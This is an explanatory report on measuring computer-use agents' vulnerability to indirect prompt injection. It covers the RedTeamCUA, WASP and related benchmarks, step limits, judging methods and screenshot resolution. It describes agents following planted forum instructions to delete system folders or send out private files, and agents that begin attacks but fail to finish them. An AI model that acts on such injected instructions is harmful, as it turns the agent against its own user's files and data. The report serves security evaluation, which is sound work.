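# How Test Settings Change the Measured Security of Computer-Use Agents: Injected Content, Step Limits and Screen Resolution

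## How a computer-use agent is attacked and how its security is measured

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer much as a person would, by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A user gives it a task in plain language, such as filling in a form or installing a program. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such agents. Many of the pages an agent reads come from strangers, and the agent can act on whatever its user has given it access to. A stranger who plants instructions in a page may therefore get the agent to act against its user. Researchers estimate how often this would happen by planting such instructions in test environments and counting the runs in which the agent follows them. The result depends on both the agent and the test setup.

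### The agent's loop

The model never touches the computer directly. It works through a harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, carries out its actions and decides when a run ends. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. One round of work goes as follows:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the user's task and the record of earlier rounds.
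2. The model decides what to do next and returns an action, for instance a left click at a certain pair of pixel coordinates.
3. The harness performs that action on the computer.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the next round begins.

The run ends when the model returns a final answer instead of an action, or when the harness reaches its step limit. A step is one round of looking and acting, and the limit prevents endless loops and runaway costs. The sample code in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, sets the limit at ten steps by default. A step can include several actions, because current models from both companies can return a short batch, such as clicking a field and typing into it, which the harness runs in order before the model looks again. Ten steps may therefore cover much more work for one agent than for another.

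Harnesses also differ in what they show the model. Some shrink the screenshot and then have to scale the model's coordinates back up before clicking. Others supplement or replace the screenshot with the page's code or an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the elements on screen. Harnesses also differ in how the model acts. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model control the interface by writing short scripts, with structured clicks and keystrokes as an alternative. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a web agent's harness into four stages: interpreting the user's goal, perceiving the page, planning, and executing the action. Hostile text on a page can be filtered out, ignored or acted on at any of the last three stages.

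In a security test, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful actions do no real damage. The sandbox is typically a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to a saved state after every run, with invented files and connections to copies of websites. Anthropic and OpenAI advise developers to isolate agents in daily use too. But an agent that pays a real bill needs access to a real account, so isolation in daily use is never as complete as in a test.

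### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read while doing a legitimate task for its user. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), by Liao, Jones and colleagues, describes a case in which a user wants to install a small software package and asks the agent to follow the advice in a forum thread. One comment gives the correct installation command but adds that the reader must first delete an unrelated system folder. A person would probably find that odd, but an agent may delete the folder, install the package and report that the job is done. Since the package works, the user has no immediate reason to suspect anything.

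The attacker in this story needs only a comment box that is open to everyone and a fair guess that people who visit a thread about a package want to install it. The attacker does not have to break into the forum, access the model or know what the user typed. The injected content (the text, image or page element that carries the attacker's instructions) could just as easily be in an email or a shared document. In an account of the defences in its Chrome browser, Google calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to browsers that act for their users. It says the injected content can appear in places including malicious sites, third-party frames inside other pages, and user reviews.

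The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the words on the page as one input, and it cannot reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Model developers want it to apply a rule such as OpenAI's, under which only direct instructions from the user count as permission, however urgent or official the text on screen looks. It is hard to get a model to apply this rule every time, and Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands in page content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

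Two related risks need separate tests. A user may directly ask the agent to do something harmful, or a page may mislead the agent with a deceptive button or a pre-ticked box without giving it any instruction.

### What the tests count

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, as the test defines success. The attempt rate (AR) is the share in which the agent starts to pursue that goal, whether or not it finishes. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, a collection of test cases with malicious instructions displayed on web pages, define the two over the same total:

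AR = N(attempted) / N

ASR = N(successful) / N

Here N is the number of attack cases. An agent has to start on a goal before it can complete it, so AR can't be lower than ASR when the same judge scores both. A third measure, utility, is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack present. It should be reported with the other two because an agent that does nothing has an AR and ASR of zero. High utility doesn't show that an agent is safe either, since in the forum case the agent installs the package but also deletes the folder.

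A test also needs a way to judge each run. One option is a script that inspects the machine afterwards and checks, for example, whether the folder still exists. The result does not depend on which route the agent took, and wording on a web page cannot influence it. However, the script checks only outcomes, so it gives the same result for an agent that tried to delete the folder but mistyped the name as for one that refused.

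To catch attempts, researchers usually give the record of the run to another language model and ask it what the agent was trying to do. Cao and colleagues give three models the attacker's task, the user's task and the record, and a majority vote decides both whether the agent attempted the attack and whether it succeeded. This method catches the mistyped name. But the record may contain the attacker's own text, and Liao and colleagues object that an injection might mislead the judging models as well as the agent.

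For attacks embedded in web pages, Wu and colleagues instead add code to the test page that logs which buttons the agent presses and what it submits in forms. This works even for commercial agents whose internal records outsiders can't see, but the log would miss a folder deleted elsewhere on the computer.

The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of judge. A capability failure is a run in which the attack fails because the agent could not do what was needed, not because it resisted. Wu and colleagues look for such failures by pairing each attack with a harmless twin that demands the same interaction. If the attack tries to induce an unsafe download, the twin removes the malicious content and simply asks the agent to click the download button. When the agent fails at both, they drop the case from the calculation:

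ASR = N(successful) / (N − N(capability failures))

Cao and colleagues divide successful attacks by all cases. The same behaviour can therefore produce two attack success rates. The rate that excludes capability failures is higher if there are any such failures and at least one attack succeeds.

### Five conditions for a successful attack

For the attack in the forum thread to succeed, several things have to happen in order. The agent must open the thread, and the comment must appear in what the harness shows the model, in a form the model can read. The model must then take up the instruction as something to do. After that it must manage to delete the folder before the run ends, and no safeguard may stop it. Written as probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, this gives:

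ASR = P(reach the injected content) × P(see it, given reached) × P(adopt it, given seen) × P(finish within the step limit, given adopted) × P(not blocked by a safeguard)

Suppose researchers run an attack 1,000 times with no safeguard switched on, so that the last factor is 1. The agent reaches the thread in 700 runs. It can see the comment in 630 of these, adopts the instruction in 378, and finishes in 189. The first four factors are therefore 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the ASR is about 19%. If the researchers allow more steps and only the fourth factor changes, rising to 0.9, the ASR rises to about 34%.

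| Invented case | Reach | See | Adopt | Finish | Not blocked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 19% |
| Same agent, more steps | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 34% |
| Warier agent that always finishes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 | 19% |

In the second row the ASR rises to about 34%, though the agent is no easier to persuade than in the first row. The attempt rate would have shown this, since it is the product of the first three factors and stays at about 38% in both rows. The third row is a different agent, half as likely to adopt the instruction once it has seen it, but its ASR is the same as in the first row, so comparing the two agents on ASR alone would make them look equally secure.

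The denominator can change the figure just as much. Of the 1,000 runs in the original test, 300 never reached the thread and 189 adopted the instruction without finishing. If the harmless twin also failed in all 489 of those cases, Wu and colleagues' method would give a rate of 37%, or 189 successes out of the remaining 511 cases.

The multiplication is exact as long as each factor is measured only on runs that passed the previous stage. Because a blocked action is also unfinished, the fourth factor has to measure whether the agent would have finished if no safeguard had intervened. The factors also don't vary independently in practice. Extra steps give an agent more time both to find the thread and to delete the folder, so they may raise both the first and fourth factors.

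Safeguards act at different points in the chain. OpenAI recommends asking the user for confirmation just before a deletion, which acts on the fifth factor. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that scan screenshots for likely injections and steer the model to check whether an instruction came from the user. This makes the model less likely to adopt an injected instruction, which lowers the third factor.

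Researchers already sort failed attacks in similar ways. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) studies agents that call software tools and do not look at a screen. It separates runs that ended before the agent met the injection from runs in which the agent met the injection but did not follow it. *MUZZLE* (2026), a system that writes and revises attacks automatically, records a success when the agent adopts and completes the attacker's goal, and a partial success when the agent adopts the goal but does not complete it. After a failure, the system checks whether the planted text entered the model's input. If not, it tries another spot on the site, because rewording text the model never reads would not help. Otherwise, it rewords the text.

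### Live sites and closed copies

Researchers could test an agent on the real web to learn how it fares in real use, but their attacks could harm other people. To run the forum attack, they would have to post a malicious comment on a public site, where other people's agents could read it and delete their users' folders. They could instead look for injections that criminals have already planted, but *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of agents that search the web, points out that failing to find any would not show that an agent is robust to them.

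Live tests are also hard to repeat. Pages change between runs, and *WebHarbor* (2026) notes that bot detection and regional restrictions also make test conditions hard to control. *WebForge* (2026) notes that tasks written for live sites become invalid unnoticed as the content changes. If an agent does better in June than in May, the agent may have improved or the page may have changed.

Researchers therefore test agents on copies of real websites. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a set of safety tests for computer-use agents, uses rebuilt phishing sites because the real ones soon vanish, and a simulated Gmail because Google's login checks make live accounts difficult to automate. Tests on a copy harm nobody, and researchers can give every agent the same page in the same state.

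Replica sites are less realistic than live ones. *WebHarbor* warns that a replica can look right but lack working search, accounts or payments, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that mock sites and cached pages are less complex than the real web. According to *AI Sandboxes* (2026), an agent's success with sandboxed tools is also no evidence that permission checks will hold when it uses a real account.

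Some designs combine controlled and live evaluation. Cao and colleagues put the attack on a replica page and then send the agent back to the actual website, which contains the attack but leaves the rest of the test exposed to changes in the site. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) treats controlled and live evaluations as complementary evidence, neither of which can replace the other. For attacks that would endanger bystanders, though, researchers can often responsibly run only controlled evaluations.

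Designers of a closed test must also fix conditions that vary in real use. They choose where the agent starts, how large its screenshots are, where the injected content appears and how it is worded, and how many attempts the attacker gets. They also choose the step limit and the harness and safeguards around the model.

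## The starting point: failing to reach an attack is not resisting it

An agent that never opens the forum thread cannot follow the malicious comment in it. When the attack success rate is calculated over all cases, that run counts the same as one in which the agent read the comment and refused. How often agents fail to reach the attack depends on where the test begins. An agent that starts on the page with the injected content always encounters it, while an agent that starts at the beginning of the user's task has to navigate to that page and may not reach it.

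Liao and colleagues, at Ohio State University, ran into this problem in their first experiments for RedTeamCUA, the test environment behind the forum example. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, often failed to find the page that carried the attack, so a low attack success rate would have reflected poor navigation more than caution. They therefore built the environment so that a test can begin either at the start of the task or on the page that carries the attack. Their results are the main evidence on how much this choice matters.

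### RedTeamCUA's cases and its two modes

RedTeamCUA connects a desktop to a small, closed set of websites. The desktop is an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Its browser connects to copies of three services: a Reddit-style forum, the chat service RocketChat and the file-sharing site OwnCloud. An attack can therefore start in a comment and delete a folder on the desktop, or send a file from the desktop out through the chat. Scripts write the injected content directly into the sites' databases before a run, so every agent sees the same page.

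Each case pairs a user's goal with an attacker's goal. The nine user goals cover installing software, changing a system setting and setting up a project. In all of them the user tells the agent to look up instructions on one of the three sites and carry them out. The 24 attacker goals follow the traditional division of computer security into confidentiality (sending a private file to a stranger), integrity (deleting or altering files) and availability (stopping a service or filling the disk). Every pair comes in four variants, because the user's request can be general or specific and the injected instruction can be in ordinary language or in code:

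9 × 24 × 2 × 2 = 864 cases

In the mode that Liao and colleagues call Decoupled, the harness performs prepared actions that bring the agent to the page with the injected content. The agent then has ten steps. In End2End mode, it starts at the beginning of the task and has 50 steps. Most of the published results come from Decoupled mode. They cover the full benchmark, with three runs per case, and an attack counts as successful if it works in at least one run. The attack success rate was 42.9% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% for Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent of early 2025. Operator asks the user to confirm risky actions and stops when it suspects an injection. When the researchers approved all these checks, as an inattentive user might, its rate was 30.9%.

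They ran End2End on only 50 of the cases, which gives a direct comparison for three set-ups, all of them now history:

| Agent | Decoupled, 10 steps | End2End, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator without checks | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

Every rate fell by at least half. Liao and colleagues attribute this largely to the agents' limited ability, such as their failure to reach the right page. That explains part of the drop, but the starting point isn't the only difference between the two columns.

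### What else changed along with the start

The step limit rose from 10 to 50. Some increase was unavoidable because an agent needs steps to find the page, but the agent may also have had more steps left for the attack once it got there. A 10-step limit cuts off longer attacks, so the higher limit should have raised the End2End rates and cannot explain why they fell.

The choice of cases can explain some of the difference. Liao and colleagues picked the 50 cases with the highest attack success rates across agents in the Decoupled runs, and the Decoupled column appears to reuse those same runs. When cases are picked for their high scores, some of those scores are high by luck, so even a second round of Decoupled runs would probably have produced somewhat lower rates.

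The number of tries probably changed too. The Decoupled figures give the attacker the best of three runs, while the End2End results list one outcome per case, which suggests a single run. The full benchmark allows an estimate of how much this matters, because Liao and colleagues also report how often an attack worked in at least two of the three runs and how often in all three. A case with two successes appears in two of these rates and a case with three successes in all of them, so adding the rates and dividing by three gives the average success per run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

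(42.9% + 32.5% + 21.6%) / 3 = 32.3%

Going from the best of three runs to a single run thus lowers Claude's rate by a quarter, even with the same starting point. By the same calculation, Operator's rate falls from 30.9% to 17.8% without checks and from 7.6% to 2.9% with them. The drop is probably smaller on the 50 selected cases, where the attacks worked more reliably.

Finally, the users' requests differed slightly. In early Decoupled runs, some agents left the correct page to check whether it was the right one, then used up steps getting back. Liao and colleagues reworded the requests so that the agent would recognise where it was. Nobody has measured how the rewording affected the attack success rate.

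A test that isolates the effect of the starting point would run the same cases from both starting points, with the same wording, step limit and number of runs. No one appears to have published such a test.

### Where the End2End runs ended

Liao and colleagues read through the End2End runs by hand and recorded how each one ended, so we can count the runs in which the agent reached the attack. This is a better way to approach the question than comparing the two modes. The table below sorts the outcomes by the conditions an attack has to meet. "Adopted" covers both successful attacks and runs in which the agent said it would follow the injected instruction but could not carry it out.

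| Agent | Reached the page | Adopted, of those that reached it | Finished, of those that adopted | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 (70%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Operator without checks | 39 of 50 (78%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 (78%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
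| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

An agent that reached the page and ignored the injected content may never have had it on screen, so the third column reflects both whether agents saw the content and whether they adopted it. The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an attack success rate of 60%. Ten of its runs stopped abruptly, and its published outcomes add up to 47 runs instead of 50. The table also leaves out Operator with its checks on, because the checks ended 33 of the 50 runs.

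When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the page, the attack succeeded in 25 of 35 runs, or about 71%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 55% to 84%, but the point estimate is well above the 50% success rate across all runs. Attacks on this agent failed mainly because it never found the page, which happened in 15 of the 25 failed runs. In seven others it tried the attack and failed, and in three it ignored the injection.

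Operator without checks failed to reach the page in 11 runs, but in 16 others it reached the page and ignored the injected content, so failing to arrive was not the main reason the attacks failed. Inconsistency explains those 16 runs better than lack of ability does, since on the full benchmark this agent carried out the attack at least once in 31% of cases but all three times in only 6%. A single run will often miss an attack that would have worked on another try.

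Whether the agent reached the injected content also varied from run to run. Operator got lost 4 times with its checks on and 11 times with them off. The checks react to the injected content, so they should make no difference before the agent finds it.

End2End mode also gave the agents a lot of help. Their standing instructions included directions for finding a forum in the alphabetical list and the address of the file-sharing site, and required them to stay within the site. Many of the users' requests included the name of the subforum to look in or the colleague to ask. An agent with a vaguer task on the open web may choose among dozens of pages, perhaps one of them hostile, and neither mode measures how often it would pick that one.

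### Newer agents arrive, and some refuse

The attack success rate rose from 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5. Among runs that reached the attack, the share that adopted it barely changed, from 91% to 89%. Nearly all of the increase came from the newer model finding the page and completing the attack more often, not from it being more gullible. The 83% covers only the 46 Opus 4.5 runs with a recorded outcome. Depending on the other four, the rate over all 50 cases lies between 76% and 84%.

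Claude Opus 4.6 was at least as capable, finding the page every time and completing every attack it attempted. But in 25 runs, it identified the injected content as an attack in its reasoning and continued with only the user's task. Opus 4.5 did so in three runs. Opus 4.6's attack success rate was therefore 50%, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the mix of outcomes behind it was completely different. Better navigation would make Claude 3.7 Sonnet more dangerous, whereas Opus 4.6 already had no navigation failures. Liao and colleagues selected the test cases by how well the attacks worked on the older agents, so the selection does not inflate success rates against the newer models.

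With these newer results, the highest reported End2End rate rose from 50% in the abstract of Liao and colleagues' conference paper to 83% in the later version, which includes Opus 4.5.

Agents have become more capable since then. *Computer-use leaderboards*, compiled by Yutori, a company in the field, lists a success rate of 86.0% in August 2026 for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark that RedTeamCUA takes its desktop from. If agents' limited ability were the only thing holding attacks back, attack success rates should be rising too.

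They are not, or not everywhere. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a technical report on an agent of that name, gives RedTeamCUA results for four models that work from screenshots alone:

| Task success | ASR |
|---|---|
| 70.5% | 36.6% |
| 74.0% | 16.4% |
| 75.7% | 15.6% |
| 80.7% | 0.7% |

Here the attack succeeds less often against more capable models, the reverse of the pattern between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a model that completes four in five of its users' tasks is plainly not safe just because it is too inept to carry out an attack. These figures are not directly comparable with the End2End ones. They must come from a larger set of cases, because 50 single runs cannot produce a rate of 0.7%. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, likewise recorded no success in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet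 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

An agent's ability and its resistance to attack can therefore rise or fall together, or one can rise while the other falls. The attack success rate will rise if a developer improves only ability, but it may fall if resistance improves too.

### Security by incompetence

The gap between starting an attack and completing it was much wider in an earlier benchmark, *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Meta tested agents on copies of a Reddit-style forum and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and manage code. They paired each of 21 attacker goals with two user goals and delivered each pair in two ways, for 84 cases. The test begins by sending the agent to a page that contains the injected content, so the agent has less navigation to get wrong than in End2End mode. But the attacks are often long. For example, one requires the agent to create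 an access key for the user's project and then pass it to the attacker in a web address.

Evtimov and colleagues score each run twice. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the attack diverted it from the user's goal, which is close to an attempt rate. A set of rules then checks the final state of the site to see whether the agent achieved what the attacker wanted. Without any added warning in the agents' standing instructions, the results were as follows:

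| Agent | What it received | Diverted | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Accessibility tree | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with tool calls | Accessibility tree | 53.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Accessibility tree and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |

For o1, this means that the attack diverted the agent in 72 of 84 cases, and the agent completed the attacker's goal in 14. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". They examined GPT-4o's actions one at a time and found that in nearly half of the cases it took a step towards the attacker's goal immediately after encountering the injection. It then often clicked on something irrelevant, and sometimes returned to the user's task.

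Some of the gap has other causes. Half of the attacks hid the harmful instruction inside a web address, and an agent can click such a link, and so leave its task, without reading the instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was diverted in 81% of these attacks and completed none of them. When the instructions were in plain text, it was diverted in 26% and completed 7%. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a screenshot may not show the whole address. If so, the agent did not complete these attacks because it failed to see the instruction, rather than because it tried and failed to carry it out.

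The agents also had different starting points. The harness logged OpenAI's models in to the sites beforehand, while Claude had to open the browser, type the address and log in by itself. The records of Claude's runs show that it tended to forget which page to start from. This extra work partly explains its low completion rate.

Incompetence is also poor protection because it disappears as agents improve. In the End2End runs of RedTeamCUA, Opus 4.5 completed 38 of the 39 attacks it attempted. The two benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but in early 2025 completed attacks alone gave little warning of this, and the rate of diversion was the better guide.

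Some researchers have drawn that conclusion and count intent as success. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) tests seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 444 cases across the same three kinds of site as RedTeamCUA. It places the agent directly on the hostile page, allows it ten steps, and scores an attack as successful if the agent shows an intent to carry it out. Its "attack success rate" is therefore an attempt rate, and comparing it with an End2End figure would make the newer models look worse than they are.

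Counting attempts captures attacks that an agent starts but cannot finish. It does not show whether the agent would resist in runs where it never reaches the injected instruction, because an agent cannot attempt an instruction it has not read.

### Pairing each attack with a harmless twin

Wu and colleagues intend their harmless twins to catch both kinds of failure. They exclude a case only when the agent fails at both the attack and the twin. If the agent fails at the attack but succeeds at the twin, they count the result as a defence.

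The adjustment can reverse a ranking, as two invented agents with 100 cases each show:

| Invented agent | Attack succeeds | Attack fails, twin succeeds | Both fail | ASR over all cases | Adjusted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Able | 30 | 65 | 5 | 30% | 32% |

Over all cases the clumsy agent looks safer. Among the cases that it could handle, it gave in more often.

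The two adjusted rates no longer describe the same cases. The clumsy agent's rate is based on 50 cases and the able agent's on 95. If the 50 are the simple ones, in which a single click is enough to do the damage, the clumsy agent's 40% may reflect those cases more than its judgement, and the able agent might do just as badly on them.

Wu and colleagues tested how far this affects their main conclusion, that the harness and the model both shape an agent's security. They fitted a statistical model that allows some tasks to be more dangerous than others, so that an agent does not look bad merely because its hard cases dropped out. They also found that the chance of dropping out depended very strongly on the harness and the model (p < 10⁻³¹), so the premise of the objection is correct. However, when they relabelled the dropped cases in extreme ways and repeated the analysis, the effects of the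 harness, the model and their combination all remained significant (p < 10⁻³⁹).

That settles whether harness and model matter, but not how large any one agent's rate is. The harness with the lowest adjusted rate in the study, 20%, could handle only 61% of the cases. Its rate over all cases would be about 12% if every dropped case counted as a failed attack, and 51% if every one counted as a success. For one of the most vulnerable harnesses, with an adjusted rate of 42% and far fewer dropped cases, the same calculation gives a range of 36% to 51%. The true rates are unlikely to be at either extreme, but the ranges overlap, so the ranking depends on assuming that the dropped cases resemble the others. Comparing agents only on cases that all of them can handle would avoid this assumption, but the test would be smaller and easier.

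Random variation between runs also biases the adjusted rate. A capable agent may resist an attack and then happen to fail the twin, so the case is excluded even though the defence was real. Successful attacks are always counted, so this error can only raise the adjusted rate. The opposite error occurs when the agent tries to carry out the attack but fails, then completes the twin and is wrongly counted as having resisted. This is quite likely with long attacks, because the twin asks for the interaction directly, while under attack the agent has to fit it in alongside the user's task.

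A twin also has to start from the same point as the attack. Before their experiments, Liao and colleagues checked that every agent could complete the users' tasks within ten steps when no attack was present. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed this check, which showed that it could do the tasks once it was in the right place, but it then failed to find the page in 15 of its 50 End2End runs.

### When the failure verdict is itself wrong

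All of this assumes that when a test scores a twin as a failure, the agent really failed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption for ordinary capability tests in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They had two language models rejudge 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every one on which the models disagreed.

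They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected its work. One agent, for example, was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked for. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible, for instance because it required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. Judging such runs is hard even for people. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of failure verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the judge or group.

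Marking completed twins as failures would noticeably change an adjusted attack success rate. If the invented clumsy agent had really completed 10.7% of the 50 twins it was marked as failing, about five of the dropped cases would have been defences. Putting them back lowers its rate from 40% to 36%, halving the gap with the able agent's 32%. Failing an impossible twin, by contrast, is no evidence of whether the agent could have done the work.

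The error rate for Wu and colleagues' twins may well be lower. In most of them, the outcome to check is a click on a known button or a known value in a form. Of the five benchmarks, the one that works most like this checks records and fields in business software, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs of it. The highest error rates, about 22%, came from two benchmarks that compare an agent's written answer with an expected one.

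The audit is also relevant to sorting runs after the fact. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their two model judges' input, one judge changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13, and both missed much of the correct work they had recognised before. The model that decides in *WASP* whether an agent was diverted receives only reasoning and actions. Because the audit covered only failures, it does not estimate how often the reverse mistake occurs, in which a test passes a twin that the agent did not complete and a capability failure is therefore counted as a defence.

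## Screen resolution: what the agent can see

An agent that reaches the page with the injected content still has to see that content. In the forum example, the malicious comment must be on the part of the page that the screenshot captures, and it must stay legible if the screenshot is shrunk before it reaches the model. Both depend on the screen resolution, which in tests often differs from what people use.

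### From the page to the model

A browser shows only the part of a page that fits in its window, the viewport. If the malicious comment starts 1,000 pixels down the page and the viewport is 1,080 pixels high, the first screenshot includes the comment's first lines. If the viewport is 720 pixels high, the agent sees the comment only after scrolling, and it may not scroll that far if it finds an installation command further up.

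The harness then takes the screenshot and may leave some things out. Anthropic says that while Claude Code, a programming agent that can also control a desktop, is working, it hides apps the user has not approved. Malicious text in a hidden chat window would not appear in the screenshot.

Next, the harness or the model's provider may shrink the image. If L is the longest side allowed, the software multiplies every length in the image by

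s = min(1, L / longest side)

The minimum keeps s from rising above 1, so an image within the limit keeps its size. For a 1920×1080 screenshot and a limit of 1280 pixels, s is 1280/1920, or two thirds. The image becomes 1280×720, and text 12 pixels high shrinks to 8.

The model reads what is left and may also have earlier screenshots, but often only a few. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested six web agents on WebStep, a benchmark that measures ability rather than security. Five of the six kept only the three to five most recent screenshots. Once an injected comment no longer appears in these screenshots, it can reach the model only through the written record of earlier steps.

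Developers can also give recent Claude models a zoom function that lets the model inspect part of the screen at higher resolution before it clicks. Text that is illegible in the first screenshot may then be legible in a later one if the model zooms in on it.

### Size limits and real screens

Anthropic and OpenAI set very different limits on image size. The figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026), and the figures for GPT come from a version of OpenAI's guide written for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

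| Models | Largest image without shrinking | Recommended size |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 models | 1,568 pixels on the longest side, 1.15 million in total | 1280×720 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2,576 pixels on the longest side, 3.75 million in total | 1920×1080 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 10.24 million pixels in total, at full detail | Full size, or 1440×900 or 1600×900 to save tokens |

Anthropic's technical documentation lists the same two limits on the longest side, one for a standard tier and one for a high-resolution tier. The sample code in Google's guide for its Gemini 3 and 4 models opens a browser at 1440×900. Gemini gives its clicks as positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the screen size, so one grid unit is about 1.4 pixels wide on that browser and 3.8 pixels wide on a 4K monitor (3840×2160).

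When an image exceeds Anthropic's limits, the interface shrinks it without returning an error. A harness that treats the model's coordinates as positions in the original image then clicks in the wrong place. Anthropic calls this the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. In a security test, this fault would cause capability failures.

Because Anthropic limits both the longest side and the total number of pixels, the rule needs one more term:

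s = min(1, L / longest side, √(P / (width × height)))

P is the largest number of pixels allowed. For a 1920×1080 screenshot and the Claude 4.6 limits, the limit on the longest side alone would give a scale factor s of 0.82, but the limit on total pixels reduces it to 0.74, so the model receives an image of about 1430×804.

The next table applies this rule to the screens of three benchmarks and to several real displays. RedTeamCUA uses a 1920×1080 desktop by default. CUA-HandCrafted, Saban's browser benchmark, uses a 1280×800 viewport, and WebStep uses a 1440×900 viewport. The last two columns show how tall text that is 12 pixels high at normal size will be in the image the model receives. These heights apply if the harness sends the whole screenshot and leaves any shrinking to Anthropic.

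| Screen | Screenshot | Text height, Claude 4.6 limits | Text height, Opus 4.7 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-HandCrafted | 1280×800 | 12 | 12 |
| WebStep | 1440×900 | 11 | 12 |
| RedTeamCUA | 1920×1080 | 9 | 12 |
| Larger desktop monitor | 2560×1440 | 7 | 12 |
| 4K monitor, text at normal size | 3840×2160 | 4 | 8 |
| 4K monitor, everything doubled | 3840×2160 | 9 | 16 |
| 16-inch MacBook Pro, everything doubled | 3456×2234 | 9 | 17 |
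| Two 1920×1080 screens in one image | 3840×1080 | 5 | 8 |

The number of pixels on a screen is a poor guide to what the model can read. A MacBook Pro has nearly four times as many pixels as RedTeamCUA's desktop, but it uses twice as many in each direction to draw the same letter, so the text reaches a Claude 4.6 model at about the same size. Text is harder to read when a 4K monitor displays it at normal size or when two screens are captured as one image, because the letters then reach the model only four or five pixels high. None of the three benchmarks includes a setup like these.

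Two agents on the same screen may also receive different images. Every screenshot in the table is within OpenAI's limit, so on the 4K monitor with normal text, GPT-5.5 can receive 12-pixel letters while Claude Opus 4.6 receives 4-pixel ones. Image size could therefore cause a difference in their attack success rates.

Shrinking the screenshots does not seem to have protected Opus 4.6 on RedTeamCUA's default 1920×1080 screen. Anthropic advises against this resolution for the model because it exceeds the limits, so either the harness or the interface must have shrunk the screenshots. But the model must still have read the injected content in all 50 End2End runs, since every time it either carried out the attack or identified it as an attack.

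### Effects that pull in opposite directions

A smaller image can make an attack fail because the agent cannot read the injected text. Small or faint text becomes unreadable first, and Anthropic warns that images below about 960×540 lose too much detail for the model to identify small items on the screen.

The same blurring can help the attacker. An agent may recognise a fake from small details, such as one wrong letter in a web address or a sender's name in grey type. If the injected content is in large letters, shrinking the image can make these details unreadable while the agent can still read the injected instruction.

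Shrinking also makes clicks less accurate. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K monitor is only about 5 pixels wide once the harness has shrunk the screenshot to 1280×720. An agent that misses the checkbox may fail to finish the attack, but it may also fail at the user's task, which would lower its utility. The effect depends on the model. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled heavy shrinking better than Opus 4.6.

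A larger viewport shows more of the page, so the agent may see injected content without scrolling. It may also see other comments warning that the injected advice is malicious.

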